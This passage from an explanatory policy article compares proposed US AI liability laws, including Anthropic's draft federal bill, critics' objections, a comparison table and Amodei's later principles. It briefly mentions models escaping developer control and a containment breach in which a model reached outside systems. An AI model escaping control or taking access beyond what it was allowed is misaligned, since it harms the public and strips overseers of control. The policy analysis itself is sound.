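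Under the best-known part of the draft, the department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. That means more than 50 people killed or severely injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* quotes a company spokesperson calling the proposals "sensible policies".

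This threshold does not limit compensation. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, says it "does not absolve companies of liability", as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The draft also preserves state common law on liability, so a victim of a smaller accident could still sue for negligence. Cimino says developers would have to report a model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems, a requirement that would have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

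The public would lose state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which the draft would override. Nathan Calvin, one of several critics quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks the draft would also stop states from enforcing court orders that suspend a model's development or use. If he is right, the draft could undermine Florida's request for such an order against OpenAI. Damages would still be available, but states would lose a way to prevent harm.

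Critics also attacked the system for checking developers' claims. Charlie Bullock, who otherwise found the bill fairly reasonable, objected that evaluators would not need a government licence and so might compete to offer the least demanding audits. The Gujarat study supports his concern. Ramakrishnan called the draft "astonishingly bad". Cimino says Anthropic is considering ways to stop developers from seeking out lenient evaluators and plans to narrow the parts of the bill that override state law.

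The table compares these bargains with the three bills that offered developers a shield.

| Proposal | What the public would give up | What it would learn | Who would check | If the disclosure was false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act | Many claims over tools used by professionals | Model descriptions and instructions | A court, after an injury | Fraud would end the immunity |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Claims over the largest accidents, except for intentional or reckless conduct | Developers' safety reports | No outside check reported | A deliberate lie might help prove recklessness |
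| California SB 813, as introduced | Some claims against certified developers | Which developers had a certificate | Private certifiers | The effect on victims' claims was unclear |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Some state AI laws | Perhaps little, since proof would go to officials | Government auditors | Unsettled |
| Anthropic's October draft | State rules on disclosure, audits and incidents, and possibly some court orders | Safety plans and reports on new models | Evaluators paid by developers | Victims could still sue |

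The RISE Act has the clearest condition for ending liability protection, while the proposal discussed in the Senate talks had the strongest checks. None of the proposals clearly combines independent checks, public findings and a right for victims to sue over false disclosures.

### Anthropic's position in November

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out new principles for federal legislation on 30 November. According to InfoCom's Greek report, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants developers to remain liable under tort law even when they comply with the new rules. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could adopt stricter requirements. The October draft would instead have replaced several state rules.

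Developers would not gain immunity by complying with this plan, so they would still have a reason to avoid creating evidence. Other parts of the plan would make that harder. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), independent evaluators inside each company would also have "employee-like access". A developer could then not avoid learning about a hazard by deciding not to look for it. The plan would work better if evaluators had a legal duty to report what they found and could not lose their access for doing so.

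Amodei's principles are an outline, and Anthropic does not appear to have published a revised bill. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have proposed banning AI that is too powerful for humans to control.

Federal legislation had largely stalled by the end of November (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which improves the prospects for new rules. But President Trump suggested in September that he would not sign a bill imposing them, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each house.
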